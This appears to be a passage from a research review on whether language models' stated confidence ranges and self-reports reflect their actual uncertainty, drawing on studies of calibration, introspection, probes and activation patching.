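This comparison is relevant to run-to-run spread because token probabilities determine how often the model would write each number over many samples. A set with 90% of the probability would contain about nine in ten of the sampled answers. The written intervals contained the truth much less often than these sets did, which suggests they were narrower than the spread of the model's own single answers.

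The evidence is only suggestive, because the two methods used different prompts. GPT-4o-mini could reason briefly before writing an interval, but when asked for a single number it had to start with that number. If reasoning narrows the possibilities, as Epstein and colleagues suspect, answers that follow it will spread less than answers given at once. The written interval might therefore match the spread of answers after one particular line of reasoning but leave out the spread between different lines of reasoning. Sampling the reasoning and the number together many times would settle whether it does.

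Despite their higher coverage, the token sets had a worse interval score than the written intervals at the 90% level, because their extra width or distant misses outweighed the gain in coverage.

### Can a model describe its own answers?

If models give ranges narrower than the spread of their own answers, they may lack access to that spread when they write. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested a related ability using words instead of ranges. They asked whether a model can summarize in one reply all the answers it would give if sampled many times. Asked for the main city of France, a model might reply that it is 75% sure of Paris but that Toulouse or Marseille is possible. That summary is faithful if about three quarters of the model's sampled answers are Paris and most of the rest are Toulouse or Marseille, even though those two answers are wrong.

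Their measure, *SelfReflect*, tests whether the summary is as useful for predicting the model's next answer as a large sample of its answers. The researchers sample 50 answers from the model, then sample another and hide one of its words. A second model guesses the hidden word twice, once after reading the summary and once after reading the 50 answers. The score is the distance between the two sets of guesses, averaged over many answers and hidden words. An ideal summary would score zero because it would lead to the same guesses as the sample.

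SelfReflect detects fairly subtle faults in summaries. On 1,000 questions, it scored a good summary better than one with altered facts 99.8% of the time, and better than one that left out some possibilities or details 94.2% of the time. When a language model rated the summaries directly, it rated the good one above the incomplete one only 47.9% of the time. SelfReflect is also sensitive to stated probabilities, scoring summaries with percentages better than plain lists of alternatives in 83% of cases.

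Kirchhof and colleagues found that even the leading reasoning models of the time had difficulty writing faithful summaries of their own answers. But when the researchers sampled answers and then had a model summarize them, the summaries were faithful. The models could therefore summarize answers they were given, but had difficulty predicting what their answers would be. This finding doesn't carry over directly to probability ranges, because the samples came from one unchanged prompt and the summaries were about answers, not confidences. Models released since may also do better.

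The same idea would work for ranges, however. A second model, or a simple statistical rule, could predict the next point confidence for the Lyon claim, first from the range [0.60, 0.70] alone and then from the five numbers from 0.48 to 0.70. If the two predictions differed widely over many claims, the ranges would be poor summaries of the model's answers. Applying the method that worked for Kirchhof and colleagues would then mean collecting the point confidences first and giving them to the model before asking for a range. The new range would probably be close to [0.48, 0.70], but anyone could get that from the five numbers without asking the model again.

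## Does a reported range express the model's uncertainty or only follow the instruction?

A reported range can both follow the instruction and express uncertainty, because a model asked for a 95% interval can comply properly only by allowing for how far off its estimate may be. Bahaj and colleagues put the confidence level in the prompt partly because they think models are better at following instructions than at reflecting on what they know. But a model may follow only the visible part of the instruction, by printing two numbers in the right order with a believable gap between them.

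Suppose a model gives "300 to 500 km" for the distance from Paris to Lyon. The width could be a *readout* of something in the model's activations that reflects how accurately this model can estimate this distance. It could be an *inference* from the errors that people or models usually make on this kind of question, which anyone who read the question could also make. Or it could be a *habit*, where the model writes the sort of range that usually follows such a request, without estimating its reliability.

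These explanations make different predictions:

| Change | Readout | Inference | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher nominal level (quantity intervals only) | Wider, as the model's own distribution requires | Wider, as the usual errors on such questions require | Little change |
| More evidence in the prompt | Narrower if the model learned something from it | Narrower if the evidence looks useful | Follows the tone of similar texts |
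| New wording | Changes only if the internal state changes | Changes only if the question looks easier or harder | Changes with the style of the request |
| A second model guesses the range | Poor guesses where the two models know different things | Good guesses | Good guesses if both learned from similar text |

A reported range may partly express the model's uncertainty and partly follow the instruction, and some of these tests are easy to misread. A model could have a good internal signal of doubt but be unable to turn it into a 95% interval, so it would fail the test of nominal levels even though its ranges weren't just habit. If a second model guesses the first model's ranges poorly, that doesn't prove the ranges reflect an internal signal either, because the first model may just have odd habits, such as favoring round numbers. It is safer to compare how well the first model's ranges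 and the second model's guesses predict the first model's errors.

### The case for "just another verbal output"

Sceptics point out that a model generates statements about its confidence in the same way as everything else it writes. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* argues that models have learned how people talk about confidence, but not how often people who talk that way are right. This argument isn't enough on its own, because when a model names Canberra as Australia's capital, that answer is also generated text, and it still depends on what the model has learned about Australia. But some models do fit the sceptics' description. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time under a minimal prompt, whether they are right or wrong, so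 a user can't learn much from the number.

GPT-4o-mini's intervals mostly stayed the same width regardless of the confidence level requested. Larger and newer models widen their intervals when asked for a higher level, but not by enough. Even when the width doesn't change with the requested level, that is a better reason not to take "95%" literally than to ignore the width, which can still depend on how hard the question is.

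Sceptics can also point out that a range consists of two precise numbers. If a single answer of 0.55 is too exact to describe a vague belief, so are the ends of a range from 0.4 to 0.7. If rewording the question would change 0.55 to 0.62, it may also move each end of the range. Asking for a range around each end doesn't help, because that gives four precise numbers.

If a range's ends move when the prompt is reworded, the problem is serious for narrow ranges but less so for wide ones. Suppose each end moves independently with a standard deviation of 0.05, which gives the width a standard deviation of about 0.07. A range that averages 0.30 wide would usually come out between 0.23 and 0.37, which is still clearly wide. One that averages 0.10 wide would usually come out between 0.03 and 0.17, so its width under any one wording would be unreliable. If both ends moved together, the width would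 stay the same and only the position would be unreliable. Nobody seems to have measured how far the ends move.

The sceptics' last premise is that a range's width only restates point confidence. GPT-5's results on ordinary questions are compatible with that, but GPT-5-mini's results in the letter-shifting test are not, because its ranges narrowed while its point confidence fell. Even if the premise were true, it wouldn't show that ranges are uninformative. If point confidence carries information about errors, a width that restates it carries the same information, though the range would then be redundant.

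### Useful ranges don't require self-knowledge

There is also some evidence that reported ranges express uncertainty, because their widths respond to things that should affect them. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, ranges narrowed as the prompt gave more examples, and their widths roughly followed the error rate. In forecasting, models gave wider intervals when their estimates were worse. These results are hard to explain if the model writes much the same range every time. But an outsider who saw eighty worked examples in the prompt instead of five would also expect fewer errors, so the model could be either inferring its likely accuracy from the prompt or reporting its own internal uncertainty.

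In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) illustrate the difference with the example of a sleeping patient. An experimenter takes the patient's temperature, then wakes them and shows them the thermometer. The patient can now correctly say whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer.

A model's errors can be predicted well from another model's activations. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a model's activations as it read a question to predict whether it would answer correctly. They trained other probes to make the same prediction from a different model's activations as that model read the same question. They used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On factual questions, the best probe using another model's activations did about as well as the probe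 using the model's own for two of the three models, and in mathematics it did so for all three.

Models tend to fail on the same questions. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Ranges that were wide on generally difficult questions would therefore predict a model's errors well, even if the model had no self-knowledge.

Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own probe beat the outside probes by about 5% on all three factual question sets, but had no advantage in mathematics. This may be because the difficulty of a mathematics problem is often visible in the problem, while it is harder to tell from outside whether a model has memorised a particular fact. The 5% probably overstates how much private information there is, because one model always succeeds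 where the other fails on these questions, which misleads an outside probe that has learned to expect them to succeed or fail together.

These results concern activations, and a signal in the activations does not necessarily affect the numbers a model prints. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a finding by Miao and Ungar (2026) that models encode calibration and stated confidence in orthogonal directions. If so, a model's activations could contain a usable signal about its accuracy that is largely missing from its stated confidence.

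The same approach would work for ranges. A researcher could ask one model for its ranges and ask a second model to guess those ranges from the questions alone. The researcher could then predict the first model's errors from the second model's guesses, and check whether adding the first model's own widths improves the prediction. The widths would have to improve it more than a third model's guesses do, because guesses from two other models usually predict the errors better than guesses from one.

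### Can models report on themselves?

*Privileged access* is a way of knowing one's own states that others don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can recognize in themselves without watching how much they eat. A readout requires privileged access, unlike an inference, so experiments on introspection in language models can help show which of the two a reported range is.

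Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause it, without requiring privileged access. They asked a Gemini model to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. Comșa and Shanahan conclude that it was imitating human accounts of writing. The habit explanation predicts similar imitation when models report ranges.

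They were more willing to accept a model's report of its *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. A model can't look the setting up, but it can guess it from how predictable or strange its own text is. Because the temperature affects the text and the text affects the guess, a correct answer meets their definition.

Song, Lederman and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence and then say whether their temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, regardless of the actual setting. In a second experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than chance, and no better than other models that were given the prompt and the sentence.

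This is weaker evidence about ranges than it seems. The temperature is applied to the token probabilities after the network has computed them, so there is little reason to expect the network's activations to contain information about the setting. But the network may compute the model's uncertainty about an answer.

Song had earlier tested something that models do compute. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, gave 21 open models pairs of sentences that differed slightly, with only one of them grammatical. They measured which sentence the model itself found more probable, and separately asked it which was better English. Most models did well by both methods, but the two sets of answers agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25. (Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.)

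The researchers then checked whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than those of other models. A model resembles itself more than any other model, which could by itself produce a better match, so they controlled for similarity and included near-twins, such as versions of one model trained from different random starting points. Answers matched the probabilities of similar models better, but a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. A similar test for ranges could check whether their widths follow the spread of the model's own point confidences more closely than the spread of a near-twin's point confidences.

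### What training can add

The best evidence for privileged access comes from specially trained models. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second letter. Before training, GPT-4o was right 32.6% of the time, about as often as if it had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers trained each model on up to 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on the same facts about that model.

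After this training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly in 48.5% of cases on new kinds of task, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's correctly in 31.8%. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it (49.4% against 36.6%), so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

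One of their experiments is especially relevant to ranges because it tested whether models could predict how their own answers vary. Suppose a model asked for an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. The second letter is "a" in 70% of its answers, so it should predict "a" with a probability of 70%. The researchers sampled each prompt twenty times and compared the predicted probabilities with the actual ones. On one such task, Llama's average error was 23.0 percentage points before training and 8.7 afterwards. When Llama had learned about another model instead, its error was 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer, so they gave no direct information about how much the answers varied.

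So a model can learn to describe the spread of its own answers, at least when the answers are very short. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its answer and then works out the requested property. That would explain why the models failed when the output was longer, for example when they had to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user questioned it. Llama was right about itself in 74.5% of cases, and GPT-4o was right about Llama in 76.5%. Estimating how wrong an answer about silver supplies might be is a different task, because the error depends on the world as well as on the model.

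In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined claims about models without such training. In one of the experiments they criticise, a prompt contradicted a fact that the model knew, for instance by suggesting that Rome is the capital of France. Given examples, the model had to predict which of three classes described how strongly its activations favoured the stored fact. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Simple classifiers that saw only representations of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50% and 57% of the time. Success on the task therefore doesn't require a model to examine its own activations. However, the classifiers had more examples to learn from, so their results don't show that the models used the same shortcut.

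They also set a stricter condition than privileged access, requiring the model to represent its own state *as* a state of itself. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number exceeds a threshold could be perfectly accurate without doing this. By the same standard, a model that gives a wide range whenever an internal signal is weak wouldn't be introspecting. The distinction may matter to philosophers, but someone deciding whether to trust the range only needs the signal to be informative and to affect the width.

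*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed. *Looking Inward* shows that training can produce some of this access, but it doesn't show that a model without that training uses such access when a prompt asks for a range.

### How a model computes its confidence

Researchers can also look inside a model while it states its confidence. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) did this in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, mainly with Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model trivia questions with answers it had produced earlier, then asked for its confidence in each answer. They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence when asked or beforehand.

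The model's stated confidence depended heavily on its activations at the line break just after the answer. At that point the model has processed the question and answer but not the request for confidence. When the researchers replaced these activations with those from a question where the model had been less confident, its stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer in the prompt were the same. Swapping in activations from a question where it had been equally confident had much less effect, so the activations at the line break seem to hold information about confidence and not just about the particular answer.

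Another experiment blocked connections between parts of the prompt. With a short prompt that asked for a confidence from 0 to 9, blocking the final position's access to the question and answer changed the number in about 10% of cases, no more than a control did, while blocking its access to the line break changed the number in up to 21%. The model therefore seems to evaluate the answer early, store the result and retrieve it later. The stored result is more than a copy of the token probabilities, since six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%.

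This is good evidence against the habit explanation for single confidence numbers, at least in the models tested. But it doesn't distinguish a readout of the model's own uncertainty from an inference based on the answer's text. Gemma processed its earlier answer as ordinary text, so its activations would have been identical if another model had written the same words. It may have stored a judgement of how well the answer fits the question, which another model could also make. One could check by asking a second model for its confidence in Gemma's answers. If the second model's confidence predicted Gemma's errors just as well, Gemma's stated confidence would contain no information that another model couldn't provide.

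Kumaran and colleagues studied single numbers, but the same activation swap would also show whether a model stores the width of a probability range separately from its point confidence. A researcher could pair answers whose ranges have the same midpoint but different widths, such as [0.5, 0.7] and [0.4, 0.8], and swap their stored activations. If the width changed and the midpoint didn't, the model would be storing information that the point confidence doesn't contain. If only swaps between answers with different midpoints had any effect, the width would probably just restate the point confidence.

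### Should a range match the spread of answers?

Even a model with perfect access to its own uncertainty might report ranges that don't match how much its answers vary. Suppose a model gives Canberra a 70% chance of being Australia's capital and Sydney 30%. If it is trying to be right as often as possible, it should answer "Canberra" every time. Its answers would not vary, even though it is far from certain. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) similarly argues that a model aiming for the best response should give its top answer a higher token probability than that answer's chance of being correct.

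*BehaviorBench* (2026) gives a reason not to treat the spread of a model's sampled answers as the standard for every description. It compared sampling a model many times with having it describe the whole distribution in one reply, as ways to predict how people's choices are distributed. Most general-purpose models were more accurate when they described the distribution. However, this result concerns other people's behaviour, not the model's own uncertainty.

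In the opposite case, the model has a stable internal estimate but its reports are noisy. The estimate might be 0.7, for example, while the model prints 0.6 when asked how sure it is and 0.8 when asked how likely the claim is. A range of [0.68, 0.72] would describe the estimate well but exclude both numbers, and the inconsistency would come from the point confidences. A user who sees only one of those numbers would still want a range that includes the noise.

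Levi distinguishes imprecision, where a range is a margin of error around a definite belief, from indeterminacy, where the belief has no definite value. ProbInt's request for the smallest probability the model considers "plausible" suggests imprecision. But Yang and colleagues also describe the lower probability as what the evidence certainly justifies, which is closer to indeterminacy. A model with a settled view based on thin evidence could reasonably give a narrow range on the first reading and a wide one on the second.

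Betting choices could in principle show whether a reported range reflects an indeterminate belief or a definite one reported with noise. Suppose a model reports [0.4, 0.7] for a claim and can buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. If it has a definite belief of 0.55 that it reports with some noise, it should usually buy at 50 cents and sell at 60. If its belief is indeterminate in Walley's sense, it should refuse both to buy and to sell at either price. A model may also refuse bets for unrelated reasons, such as training that discourages gambling, so the researcher would have to offer it bets with known odds to check for this.

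It is also possible that a model has no belief that persists from one prompt to the next, and that each wording produces a new number. A range could then describe only the spread of those numbers. The results from Gemma count somewhat against this, because they suggest that the model forms an evaluation before it reads the request for confidence. Later text in a prompt can't change activations at earlier positions. If the request follows the answer, rewording the request can therefore change only how the model retrieves and reports the stored evaluation, while rewording the question can change the evaluation itself. A range that describes the model's belief need not cover changes caused by rewording the request, but a range meant to show users how far to trust a single reported number must include them.
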